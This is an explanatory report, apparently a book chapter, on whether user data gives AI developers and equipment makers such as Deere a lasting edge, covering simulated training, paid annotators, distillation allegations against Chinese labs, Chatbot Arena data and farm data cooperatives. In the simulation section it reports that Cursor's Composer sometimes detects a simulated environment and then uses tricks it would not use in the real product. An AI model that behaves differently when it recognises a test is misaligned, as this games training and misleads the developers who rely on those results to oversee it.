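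Changes within one company over time are more informative than differences between companies, because much about the company stays the same. Google's and Meta's changes in rank in autumn 2026 are evidence that other factors can outweigh audience size over a few months, but they don't rule out a slow benefit from data that builds up over years.

### What the price of Cursor reveals

SpaceX's willingness to pay $60 billion is evidence that its managers thought Cursor would help them catch up. But the price was for all of Cursor, not only its data.

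In the abandoned funding round, investors were about to value Cursor at $50 billion as an independent business, including its revenue, staff and data. SpaceX paid $10 billion more. That premium is a rough measure of what SpaceX paid for the benefits it hoped to gain by combining the companies, including using Cursor's records to train Grok, selling Grok to programmers through Cursor, and controlling the engineers' work. SpaceX may have valued these benefits at more than $10 billion, and the price doesn't show how much of the premium was for the data.

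SpaceX also paid in its own shares, just after they had risen sharply, and a company that thinks its shares are overvalued has a reason to spend them freely. Managers who believe they are losing may overpay for anything that might help.

Cursor gave up its independence largely to get computing power. Companies value most what they are short of, so a company with plenty of data will especially want chips, while one with plenty of chips will want data and staff. The deal suggests that each side thought it needed both, but we cannot infer from it whether chips or data contribute more to a leading model.

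## Can a developer without many users get the same learning another way?

A developer that cannot buy a company like Cursor can still look for substitutes for that company's users. It can train a model in simulated environments or on a stronger model's answers, pay experts, start from an open-weight model, or use chat logs that others have published. Developers with many users do most of these things too, so the advantage of having users depends on how much they add to these other methods.

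### Practice in simulated environments

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has plenty of users. But it trained UI-TARS-2, its agent for operating software, mainly on the agent's own attempts at practice tasks. Language models helped write the tasks, according to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*. To make a hard search question, for example, a model took facts about a band from Wikipedia, removed the most revealing ones and made the rest vaguer. Other tasks covered the functions of 690 websites, and some were small computer games, including new ones programmed by models.

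The agent attempted the tasks on several thousand virtual machines, which are simulated computers running Windows, Ubuntu or Android. Successful attempts became examples for the agent to imitate in the next round, and the rest went into an earlier, broader stage of training. As the agent improved, a larger share of its attempts succeeded, so each round produced more of these examples.

This loop needs a way to score attempts without a user. In a game, a short script reads the score. For a search question, another model compares the agent's answer with the correct one. Many website tasks have no single correct answer, so UI-TARS-2 itself judged each attempt from its text and last five screenshots. On 300 attempts that people had labelled, its F1 score was 83.8 out of 100. (F1 is high only if the judge passes most of the successful attempts and most of the attempts it passes were successful.)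 The judge passed too many failures, but training on its verdicts still worked. ByteDance attributes this to the many correct steps that even a failed attempt can contain.

Reinforcement learning raised the agent's success rate from 64.6% to 73.3% on a test of Android apps and from 43.0% to 47.5% on a test of desktop software, although the agent had practiced mostly on websites in a browser. Its average score across fifteen games rose from 44% to 60% of the human level, but its scores fell in three games and progress stalled in some. ByteDance suspects that the base model's reasoning ability limited progress where it stalled.

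Simulation also has a statistical advantage over live use. Dmytro Dzhulgakov works at Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for training Cursor's Composer 2. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dzhulgakov explains that a developer can have a model try the same simulated task 16 or 128 times, whereas a customer's request normally gets one try. If the model's true chance of success is *p*, the typical error in estimating it from *n* tries is

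√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

When *p* is 50%, the error is 50 percentage points after one try, 12.5 after 16 and about 4.4 after 128. Training can then reward each try based on how far its score is above or below the group's average. If 2 of 16 tries succeed, the average is 0.125, so in the simplest version a success gets a reward of 0.875 and a failure gets −0.125.

Cursor teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulation before training it on live use, because a failed attempt in simulation wastes some computing time rather than annoying a customer, and because people won't use a coding agent until it is fairly good. Dzhulgakov compares the live training to "the cherry on top". Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, hopes it will become "a big, big cherry". Cursor has one of the fastest live training loops, so their comments are fairly strong evidence that users are not yet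 the main source of a coding model's ability.

A developer that relies on simulation needs fewer users but more chips. Practice environments for coding are easy to find, because GitHub hosts a huge number of public programs and a model can install whatever a program needs to run. Some companies also sell ready-made environments, though Cursor doesn't use them. Running the environments is harder. A single attempt may take fifty steps and last five or ten minutes, and Cursor spread the work for Composer 2 over four groups of computers around the world.

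The user is the hardest part to simulate. Jackson and colleagues consider models that imitate users promising, but argue that such models inevitably introduce errors. An automatic test that confirms a sign-up form rejects empty email addresses can't show whether the programmer will find the error message clumsy or resent the agent for rewriting three other files. Cassano says that Composer can also sometimes detect a simulated environment, and then tries tricks it would not use in the real product.

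### Paying experts

ByteDance paid annotators to produce some of the missing data. It installed recording software on their own computers and asked them to think aloud as they worked. It had first tried adding explanations to finished recordings, but annotators could rarely reconstruct what they had been thinking. Experts demonstrated complex tasks, while novices attempted unfamiliar ones, so the recordings also showed people searching for help and recovering from mistakes.

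Annotators also supervised the latest version of the agent as it worked, accepting each action it proposed or substituting a better one. This gave ByteDance on-policy data much like Cursor's, with paid staff instead of customers.

The main drawback is that every example adds to the cost, whereas interaction data accumulate as customers work. ByteDance does not publish what it paid, but invented rates can illustrate the range. At $50 an hour, 100,000 recordings of ten-minute tasks would cost about $830,000, which any serious AI developer could afford. At $200 an hour, 100,000 recordings of ten-hour professional tasks would cost $200 million. User data should therefore be hardest to replace for long, skilled work, although the terms for business customers keep much of that work out of training.

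A developer can get more out of its budget by having experts write marking criteria instead of marking every attempt. Another model then applies the criteria to as many attempts as the developer can afford to run. But the criteria reflect only what the experts think customers want, and they go out of date, as the work of Meta's annotators did.

### How distillation works

Distillation can replace much of this human work with answers from a better model. Suppose a developer wants its model to analyse sales data. It first writes tens of thousands of varied requests, or has a model write them. It sends these to a stronger model, the teacher, saves the answers and discards those that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run. It then trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the remaining answers one token at a time. For a request *x* and an answer with tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, training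 reduces

−Σ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. The sum is small when the student would probably have written the same answer. After enough examples, the student also answers new requests more like the teacher does.

The teacher can also score the student's answers, so the developer doesn't have to train a reward model, or write tasks for reinforcement learning. If it writes out the reasoning behind an answer, the student learns more than it would from the answer alone.

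If a teacher model improved by learning from its users, its answers will reflect some of that learning. A developer that trains a student model on those answers benefits without seeing the users' records. But the developer doesn't learn which answers users rejected, and it has to collect new answers whenever the teacher improves.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models. This ban is hard to enforce against a company that hides its identity, and it doesn't bind people who never agreed to it, such as someone who finds the outputs on a public website.

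### The copying allegations of 2026

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of breaking its terms. It counted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. The requests focused on coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a US congressional committee, according to Just Security.

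The largest alleged campaign came later. Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI lab, Qwen, had used 25,000 fake accounts, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* puts the total at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 26 a day for each account, no more than a busy customer might make, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to spot. By September, Anthropic had named Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi among seven Chinese labs whose campaigns it had disrupted, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd.

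Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. It competes with the developers it accuses, and it cites the campaigns as a reason to restrict chip exports to China. But some outside evidence suggests the practice is common. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reported that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones.

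DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not answered the February accusations when TechInformed covered them. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reported on its case. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry replied in September to a warning from several US agencies, calling the allegations groundless and describing distillation as a neutral method that American companies also use.

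Moonshot did respond when the accusation concerned its best model. In July, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused it of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, according to The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026). 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xia, joking that the company must have set a world record, since Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. Anthropic had in fact launched Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3. That is very little time to build a large model from scratch, but it could be enough to add Fable's answers late in training.

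Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its original architecture (李, 2026, *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*). Several researchers said the accusation lacked evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Dean Ball of OpenAI criticised K3's release but conceded that distillation could not account for its performance.

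Both sides could be partly right, because a developer can copy millions of answers and still make most of its progress through its own engineering. The number of exchanges shows how hard a developer tried to copy Claude, but not how much its model improved as a result. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the copied answers.

The teacher model's owner can also make copying harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic has stopped users from editing conversation history, which had helped them extract Claude's reasoning. A developer that depends on distillation may therefore get less data from a rival's model just as that rival pulls ahead.

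### Building on an open-weight model

An open-weight model is a more dependable source because its owner can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. Cassano says Cursor started from the open-weight Kimi K2.5 because building its own base model first would have taken much longer. If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, developers who build on Kimi models may also be getting some of Claude's abilities indirectly.

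They still depend on someone else to pay for the next model. Ball objected to K3 because open-weight releases reduce the income of the companies that build leading models. Open-weight models can also be expensive to run. K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. It quickly attracted the users that a flywheel needs, but Moonshot didn't have the chips to serve them. Within 48 hours of the release, demand had brought the company's computers close to their limit, so it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions.

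Access to chips may also determine how soon a developer can release its next model. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, and expects the gap to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

### Public chat logs and Chatbot Arena

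Some records of real use are open to everyone. The best-known source is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operators, now called Arena, use the votes to rank the models and say that millions of these interactions are publicly available, according to The Decoder.

The companies whose models take part get more data than the public does, because they see the requests their models receive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used 2 million of these contests to estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data, Google 19.2%, and 83 open-weight models together 29.7%. The site showed some companies' models far more often than others' and retired open models at a higher rate than closed ones. It also let companies test unreleased versions in private, and Meta tested 27 before releasing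 Llama 4.

To measure how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters. They kept the amount of training constant and varied the share of the data that came from Arena. They then measured how often each copy beat a Llama model of similar size on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
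|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled. Most of the gain came early, which is consistent with a flattening learning curve. Each copy trained on about 166,000 examples. The first 50,000 or so from Arena added 19 points to the win rate, and the next 67,000 added 7. A few tens of thousands of relevant conversations may produce much of this kind of improvement, and a small developer could collect or buy that many.

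The model did not become more knowledgeable, however. Its MMLU score fell slightly, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to Arena. Repeated requests may be part of the reason, since about 7% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. The training may still have improved the model's explanations or tone, which MMLU doesn't measure. But the results show that a model can place higher on a leaderboard because its developer knows what the voters ask and like.

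Arena disputed several of these findings. It objected that the doubled win rate shows nothing about scores on the real leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a model. Singh and colleagues had cited a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's rankings. Arena's objection is still reasonable, because that correlation might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data.

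Arena also put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the researchers of counting only 8.8%. The figures differ mostly because the lower one covers only models whose developers publish more than the weights. Adding the researchers' own figure for open-weight models gives nearly 39%. Arena said it showed the best models more often because visitors prefer them, and that any company could test as many versions as its systems could handle. It estimated that picking the best of 50 private versions would raise a score by only about 11 points, an advantage that would fade as new votes came in. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking, so both sides had an interest in the outcome.

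Public logs have other weaknesses as training data. Arena's visitors tend to be software developers who like puzzles, and the site rejects requests longer than 12,000 characters, which excludes much professional work. Visitors' votes can also mislead. Surge AI, which sells human-made training data and so has a reason to find fault with free votes, checked 500 of them and disagreed with 52%. It argues that visitors favor answers that look impressive over correct ones.

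### Which tasks still need users?

Substitutes for user data work best in mathematics and in code that a computer can test, where how much a model can practice depends mainly on how much computing power its developer can afford. Users can still show which problems matter to them and what makes correct code pleasant to work with.

Users matter more when people have to judge the result, as with a legal memo or a lesson plan. A model can mark such work against written criteria, and Dzhulgakov points out that judging is easier than creating. But this marking rewards only the qualities somebody thought to write down. A test on real users can catch what automatic scoring misses, as it did with Meta's version 12.

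A small developer can run the same kind of test, but with a hundredth of the users, its margin of error is ten times as wide. An improvement of 2% or 3%, like those Cursor measured, could easily be too small to detect. A large user base therefore helps a developer tell which of its changes worked, even if it never trains on the users' data.

Physical tasks are the hardest to practise without real use. Jackson and colleagues note that robotics is much harder to simulate accurately than coding, and real trials are slow. If each attempt takes ten minutes, one robot needs more than 21 hours for 128 attempts, and somebody may have to put everything back in place each time. ByteDance's virtual machines could run all 128 ten-minute attempts at once. A company can buy more robots or, like Waymo, run its own fleet, but it pays for every machine and every hour of operation. A manufacturer that collects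 telemetry from the machines it sells gets data while its customers pay for the equipment, the fuel and the driver.

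## Who came to control the data that tractors produce?

Deere & Company, the maker of John Deere equipment, has connected more than a million of its customers' tractors, combines and other machines to its servers. Farmers buy the machines and do the work that generates the data, but Deere writes the software that collects it and most of the contracts that determine who may use it.

### What a tractor records and where the data go

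A connected tractor records its position, speed, tilt and fuel use, the temperatures and pressures in its engine and hydraulics, and a code for each fault it detects. A planter records the seed variety and planting density, and a sprayer records what it applied and where. A combine harvester measures the amount and moisture of the grain as it cuts. Combined with the machine's position, these measurements produce a yield map, which shows the farmer where a field makes or loses money.

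Deere's JDLink service sends these records to the Operations Center, an online system for managing a farm. Machines normally use the mobile network, and some new combines come with a satellite receiver for places with poor coverage. In its information for European customers, John Deere (2026) says that a machine generally takes 50 to 200 different measurements, at intervals from one second to thirty minutes. A ten-hour day can therefore produce between 1,000 and 7.2 million readings. Deere keeps them until the customer deletes the account or removes the machine from it.

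In August 2026 Deere's Operations Center covered more than 520 million "engaged" acres, an area larger than Mexico, and had 1.2 million connected machines and 450,000 monthly users (Digital Commerce 360, 2026). An acre counts as engaged if the system has a record of at least one pass over it in the past twelve months (John Deere, *Tech@Work*, 2024), so the total includes land that Deere has little data on. More than 190 million acres met Deere's stricter "highly engaged" standard, up from 147 million in its *Business Impact Report 2025* (2026). The number of engaged acres grew by only about 4% over the same period, so most of that increase seems to come from existing customers recording more of their work.

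The farmer can see most of these data by logging in, and can share them with an agronomist or another company. Deere and its suppliers also have access. Deere may let its dealers see the data so they can support the farmer, unless the farmer blocks them. If the farmer bought the tractor on credit from John Deere Financial and the loan agreement permits it, the lender can keep reading the machine's data, and can turn the connection back on after the farmer has turned it off.

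### Why ownership settles little

At a hearing in October 2015, Michael Conaway, chairman of the US House Agriculture Committee, argued that a farmer should own "or, at bare minimum, control" information about his operation. Deere declined an invitation to testify but sent a written statement, according to the committee's *Big Data and Agriculture* (2016).

Conaway was right to separate the two ideas. Someone who owns a bushel of grain can use it, sell it, destroy it or keep others away from it. The University of Maryland Extension's *Farm Data* (2017) explains that data are different because a copy is identical to the original and any number of people can use the data at once. Once a company has a copy, the farmer cannot stop it from using the data just by keeping the original.

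The Extension, a university advisory service for farmers, found no US law that dealt with the ownership of farm data as of 2016. Copyright does little to help farmers because it protects original expression, not facts such as how much maize a field produced. Trade secret law fits best, since it protects information that is valuable because competitors don't know it. But the owner must take reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and a farmer who streams it to a manufacturer may not meet that requirement unless a contract obliges the manufacturer to keep it confidential.

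Even a farmer who proved misuse might recover very little. One way to calculate damages is to ask what the company would have paid for a licence. The Extension points out that a company with data from thousands of farms can argue that any single farm's data are worth nothing to it, since its service would be just as good without them. This argument relies on the flattening learning curve, where each additional farm's data improve the service less. No farm has bargaining power alone, even though the farms' combined data are valuable. Farmers also cannot negotiate, because the terms come with the software and they can only accept or refuse them.

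In practice, control depends on contracts, accounts and technical access. Deere's account terms take effect when the company posts them, and customers accept them by continuing to use their accounts. The terms also limit Deere's liability for account-related losses to $100, as far as the law allows (John Deere, 2024). Customers can download their files and connect other companies' software, but Deere decides which data that software can fetch automatically. European customers have to fill in a request form to get other data that EU law covers.

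Some machines also need a connection for their main features to work. The 2024 licence for See & Spray, Deere's weed-detecting sprayer, required farmers to keep JDLink active and connect the machine to the Operations Center at least once every three days. John Deere (2023) reserved the right to switch the software off remotely when the licence ended.

But Deere's control is not complete. Monsanto's rival platform, Climate FieldView, used a small device to collect data directly from machines. Monsanto had sold more than 10,000 of these devices by about 2017, and over 70% of the data they streamed came from Deere planters and combines, according to AgNet West. A farmer could therefore send records from the same machine to both companies.

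### What Deere may do with pooled data

Deere's data statement of April 2026 allows the company to use customers' data to develop new products and improve existing ones. The company may also anonymise the data and combine them with data from other farms. Notes, photographs and planting plans that customers create themselves are exempt. The statement does not mention training AI, but "development of new products and services" is broad enough to include it.

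Customers can opt out of this use. In an earlier privacy statement, John Deere (2024) says that it then stops collecting much of the data and filters out the rest before improving its products. Farmers therefore share data with Deere by default, as consumers do with AI developers, even though farms are businesses and AI developers' business customers usually have to opt in.

In September 2026 Deere began giving selected US farmers access to JD, an AI assistant that answers questions about their own fields and machines. When asked why one field had more weeds than usual, JD used years of records to suggest five possible causes. It runs on another company's language model, which Deere would not name. *Deere launches Into AI Race With 'JD'* (Reichenberger, 2026) reports that Deere will not use the data it collects to train JD or any other AI system. If so, JD offers within-user learning at most.

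That promise probably covers only the data that JD uses. Deere has trained its machines' vision systems on images from customers' fields, and giving that up would be a major change. The promise is also missing from the ten-point Farmer Data Commitment that Deere published alongside JD. Deere instead says in *Your Farm. Your Data. Your Call* that it uses "aggregated, anonymized data" to improve machine performance. It also promises not to sell farm data or use it to speculate on crop prices, and to explain policy changes before they take effect.

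### What the promises and codes required

The Farmer Data Commitment follows more than a decade of similar efforts. In November 2014 the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farmers' organisation, agreed on the Privacy and Security Principles for Farm Data with other farm groups and companies including Deere and Monsanto's subsidiary The Climate Corporation. According to the principles, farmers own the information generated on their farms, and companies should collect it only with explicit consent. But the principles gave farmers no right to sue, and a company could obtain consent by having the farmer accept its standard contract, which still determined what the company could do.

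Farmers can learn what those contracts contain through the Ag Data Transparent seal, which grew out of the principles. A company answers questions about its terms, and an outside reviewer checks the answers. In 2018 Deere became the first equipment manufacturer to earn the seal, although it answered "no" to two of the ten questions. Ag Data Transparent's *John Deere* shows that the company's agreements did not address who owned the data after a transfer, or what would happen to the data if another company bought Deere. Deere explained that ownership could be "complicated and unclear" and that control mattered more. The seal therefore requires a company to describe its terms accurately but not to offer good ones. Deere's 2026 statement partly settles what would happen in a buyout, in Deere's favour, by allowing it to transfer customers' data when it sells business assets.

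Deere took a firmer position on software. US copyright law prohibits people from breaking digital locks on programs, but the Copyright Office considers exceptions every three years. In 2015 Deere opposed an exception for vehicle owners who wanted to repair or modify their machines. It argued that someone who buys a tractor gets only an "implied license for the life of the vehicle" to use its software. That October the government granted an exception for repairs, which allowed farmers to unlock the software that ran the engine. The exception did not cover programs designed mainly for telematics, the systems that transmit a vehicle's data.

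In April 2018, European associations of farmers, machinery makers and other agricultural businesses signed a code of conduct on sharing farm data. It gave the "data originator", usually the farmer, the right to decide who could access and use the data, and it recommended that contracts state what the data would be used for. Like the American principles, the code was voluntary.

EU law has since turned much of it into a legal duty. The Data Act, which has applied to connected products since September 2025, lets users get their data for free and have the manufacturer send it to another company. It also restricts manufacturers from using the data to work out a customer's finances, assets or production methods. Deere's ten principles contain nothing like this, according to The Next Web's *John Deere launches JD, an AI assistant*. The restriction matters because a manufacturer that can see a farm's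 yields and fuel use can estimate what the farmer can afford.

American farmers have some protection, because regulators can treat a broken public promise as deceptive. But Deere chose what to promise, and it can change those promises for the future.

### The Precision Planting case

The US government had an early chance to consider whether farm data gave Deere too much power. In November 2015 Deere agreed to pay The Climate Corporation $190 million for Precision Planting, which made parts that let farmers plant accurately at up to twice the usual speed. The two companies also signed an exclusive agreement that would give Climate nearly real-time access to data from Deere machines. The Justice Department sued to stop the purchase in August 2016.

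The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2016) mentions the data agreement in only one paragraph, which says it offered Monsanto "considerable value" on top of the price. The rest of the case was about planting equipment. Deere had about 44% of the US market for high-speed planting systems and Precision Planting about 42%, so the merged company would have had 86%. A farmer could get similar results by adding Precision Planting's parts to an old planter for a fifth of the price of a new Deere planter. Deere had estimated that buying its rival would let it avoid price cuts of 5–15%.

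The department listed five likely harms, including higher prices, lower quality and less innovation, but none involved data. The companies disputed the government's definition of the market. The public version of Deere and Monsanto's *Defendants' Pretrial Brief* (2017) covers the purchase and several supply agreements with other manufacturers in its description of the deal, but omits the exchange of data. The companies abandoned the purchase on 1 May 2017, five weeks before the trial was due to start, and no court ruled on any of these questions. AGCO, one of Deere's main rivals, bought Precision Planting later that year.

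The government would probably have brought the case even if neither company had collected farm data, so it is a mistake to see it as an early attempt to regulate such data. The government had strong evidence that the merger would raise the price of a particular product, and did not have to prove a more speculative harm from sharing data. Monsanto already collected data from Deere machines with its own devices, but the agreement shows that it still thought direct access was worth having.

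### Did telemetry make Deere's machines better?

Deere's best-known advances are sprayers that recognise weeds and tractors that drive themselves. Both rely on cameras, and most telemetry is of little use for training vision systems, because readings such as engine temperature contain no information about what a weed looks like.

See & Spray came from Blue River Technology, a Californian start-up that was already developing machines to tell crops from weeds when Deere bought it for $305 million in 2017. The sprayer has 36 cameras along a 120-foot boom. Software on the machine identifies each weed within milliseconds and opens the nearest nozzle, without needing a connection to Deere's servers while it works. Chris Padwick, who led this work at Blue River, told Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Uses Machine Vision and Machine Learning to Automate Agriculture* that his team had developed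 the system over seven years. The team trained it on millions of images and regularly added newly labelled ones. The article describes a model launched in 2023, so the work began around 2016, before Deere owned the company.

Customers' use may well have improved the sprayer since then. But the sprayer covered about 5 million acres in 2025, roughly 1% of the land in the Operations Center, so the number of engaged acres greatly overstates how much data Deere has for improving it. John Deere (2025) reports that in trials by outside researchers in seven US states, yields averaged 2 bushels an acre higher with See & Spray than with ordinary spraying. These trials are evidence that the product works, but they don't show whether customers' data made it better.

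The self-driving tractor is a clearer example of a data flywheel, though a small one. *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* (Miller, 2023) reports that Deere had fewer than 50 of these tractors working on farms in April 2023. With the growers' permission, software on the tractor looked for unusual scenes and saved an image whenever the tractor stopped. Deere could then upload the image for training. Engineers learned from these images that tractors were stopping for birds, so they added a category called "floaters" and taught the tractor to keep going, because the birds would fly away.

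Deere had a library of 500 million images from several product lines, but people had labelled only about 500,000 of them. Choosing and labelling useful images appears to have been a bigger constraint than collecting them. Deere also bought SparkAI, whose staff looked at images of possible obstacles and decided within seconds whether the tractor could continue. Each decision could save the farmer an interruption and provide a label for training.

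Deere's rivals also acquired technology. CNH, which makes Case IH and New Holland tractors, bought the automation company Raven for $2.1 billion in 2021. In 2024, AGCO paid about $2 billion for a majority of the agricultural technology business of Trimble, which makes positioning systems and had long sold sprayers that detect weeds on bare soil. Both companies could buy technology and engineers without first collecting as much telemetry as Deere. The purchases show that a manufacturer could enter the field without having the most connected machines, though they don't show that CNH's and AGCO's products are as good as Deere's.

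Deere's large fleet is also partly a result of its earlier success. It already sold more than half of all new planters in the United States in 2016, and the company that sells the most machines usually collects the most data. We would see the same connection between market share and data even if the data did nothing to improve the machines.

Pooled telemetry is probably more useful for predicting breakdowns. A gearbox fault that affects one machine in 10,000 each year might never occur on a particular farm, but it would occur about 100 times a year across a million machines. Deere can therefore learn the warning signs much sooner than any farmer or small manufacturer could. A large search engine has the same advantage with rare queries. Deere already sends customers maintenance alerts and uses their data to improve its diagnosis of faults, but it has not published figures on how much the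 alerts improve as more machines join.

Advice about crops may benefit even more. A programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion in seconds, but a field usually gives one result a year, which depends on the weather and soil as well as the farmer's decisions. One farm would need decades of harvests to separate these causes, but a company with records from thousands of farms could compare many soils and seasons at once. JD can already compare how different seeds performed on a farmer's own land. If Deere keeps its promise not to train JD on the data it collects, it will forgo the use for which data from so many acres should help most.

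## Did farm data cooperatives give farmers control?

Since the late 1800s, farmers have formed cooperatives to buy supplies and sell crops on better terms than each could get alone. A data cooperative applies the same idea to farm records. The best-known American data cooperative for crop farmers offered better terms than Deere, but it attracted too few members to gain much bargaining power. Dairy farmers have done far better with milk records, which they have pooled for more than a century.

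### How a data cooperative works

Members of a farm data cooperative upload files to a shared platform or connect their machines to it. They own the cooperative and elect its board, which decides who may use the records and for what. Seed companies and researchers pay for the pooled data or provide a service in return, such as comparing each member's yields with those of similar farms. After covering its costs, the cooperative can pay what is left to members as patronage dividends, based on how much business each member did with it.

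Pooling data is meant to give members bargaining power that no single farm has. Most farms are too small and uniform to show which seed or fertiliser works best, as Fulton, Pigeon and colleagues explain in *Digital Technologies and the Big Data Revolution in the Canadian Agricultural Sector* (2021). A buyer can therefore easily do without the data from one farm, but not the data from thousands that withhold it together.

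Control and income are separate benefits. A cooperative could have the democratic governance that Mendonça, Di Marzo and Abdennadher call for in *Data Cooperatives* (2025) without earning its members any money.

### The rise of GiSC

Billy Tiller, a Texas cotton farmer and former banker, and Monty Edwards, a crop insurance agent, had the idea for the Grower Information Services Cooperative (GiSC) in 2010, while trying to reduce the paperwork for crop insurance and federal farm programmes. They chartered GiSC in late 2012, and by October 2015 it had 1,300 members in 37 states, according to Tiller's testimony for the same congressional hearing that Deere declined to attend (*Statement of Billy Tiller*, 2015).

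GiSC had just opened its platform, AgXchange, which filed each record under the field it came from. To identify fields, it used maps that the federal Farm Service Agency had already drawn for every farm registered with it. A combine's yield file and a scanned insurance form for the same field could therefore be stored together. The agency had begun sending GiSC some growers' maps, with the growers' consent.

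Tiller (2017), in *Statement of Billy Tiller*, told a House subcommittee that GiSC had spoken to more than 10,000 growers and that 99.9% of them thought it was a good idea. Most of those who had not joined gave the impression that they would once AgXchange was available. But he also said that GiSC had 1,400 members by July 2017. The United States has about 2 million farms, so fewer than one in a thousand had joined. Using the platform took more of growers' time than praising the idea did.

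In March 2016 GiSC made an agreement with Farmers Edge (2016), a precision farming company, that let members view their data on both organisations' platforms. That July it announced a partnership with Farmobile (2016), whose device copies data from machines of any brand.

The most ambitious partnership was with the Agricultural Data Coalition, a non-profit whose 14 founders included the American Farm Bureau Federation, several universities and the tractor makers AGCO and CNH, but not Deere. The coalition wanted to build a repository where farmers would deposit their files once and then choose where to send them (Precision Farming Dealer, *New Farm Data Coalition Sets Goal of Building Data Repository*). In March 2017 the two organisations agreed to combine their platforms under the name AgXchange, and GiSC was to become the Growers Ag Data Cooperative (Precision Farming Dealer, 2017). The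 Farm Bureau had reason to support the plan, because 64% of respondents to its 2014 survey were sceptical or fearful about the misuse of their data (Hopkins, *Data Coalition, Growers Join To Launch National Ag Data Cooperative*).

The combination seems to have ended within a year. In July 2017 Tiller still used the name GiSC, described a different platform called AgSimp, and said the two organisations were looking for ways to cooperate. Later that year the coalition was running its own repository and planning its own farmer-owned cooperative for 2018. Ohio State University Extension's *Agricultural Data Coalition* described those plans without mentioning GiSC.

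### What GiSC's members got

Around 2018, GiSC began offering members new tools through IBM and Main Street Data. One of them, the Validator, showed a farmer how the yield in each part of a field compared with yields elsewhere under similar conditions. Membership cost $500 a year, according to AgFunderNews' *How Will Grower-Owned Digital Ag Tools Change the Game?*, and Main Street Data charged members between $0.85 and $2.50 an acre for the Validator. A farmer with 1,000 acres who chose the most expensive version would have paid $3,000 in the first year, including membership.

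Main Street Data had spent eight years gathering the yields for these comparisons from 350 combines in more than 26 states, so GiSC's members were paying for another company's data. The original plan had been for companies to pay for the members' data. The members did own a minority stake in the venture through GiSC, so they could have shared in any profits.

Tiller promised patronage dividends in 2015. In 2017 he still described the return to members mostly as a future benefit, and he reported no income from their data in either of his statements to Congress. He would have had good reason to mention any, so there was probably little or none by then.

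Members did get better contract terms. Ag Data Transparent's *GiSC* shows that the cooperative pools members' data only if they opt in, whereas Deere pools customers' data unless they opt out. Nobody can buy GiSC unless a majority of its members consent, and after a sale each member would have at least 30 days to delete their data.

But a member who opts in to pooling lets GiSC use the pooled data for any lawful purpose and sell them without asking again. After that, the member influences what happens to those data mainly by voting for the board. GiSC also warns that members may not always get their files back in the original format, which could make switching services harder.

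GiSC may have helped more farmers through its lobbying than through its platform. Tiller says GiSC helped write the Farm Bureau's policies on farm data, and he sat on the interim board that hired the director of Ag Data Transparent, according to Sullivan in *GISC*. This gave GiSC a part in the system that now checks other companies' contracts, but it also means that GiSC's founder helped set up the organisation that certifies GiSC.

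### Why crop data were hard to pool

In his 2017 testimony, Tiller, the founder of a data company, called farmers' adoption of the available tools "anemic" and said that most data sets had large gaps. For example, farmers often don't enter the seed variety into the planter, and Tiller guessed that the most common entry for corn was "CORN". Without the variety, a yield map can't help anyone choose between varieties.

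Farmers skip these entries because they see no benefit, and the benefit doesn't appear until enough farmers have filled them in. They also can't easily catch up later, because a farmer racing to harvest before a storm won't stop to correct a file, and the next chance to record a harvest is a year away.

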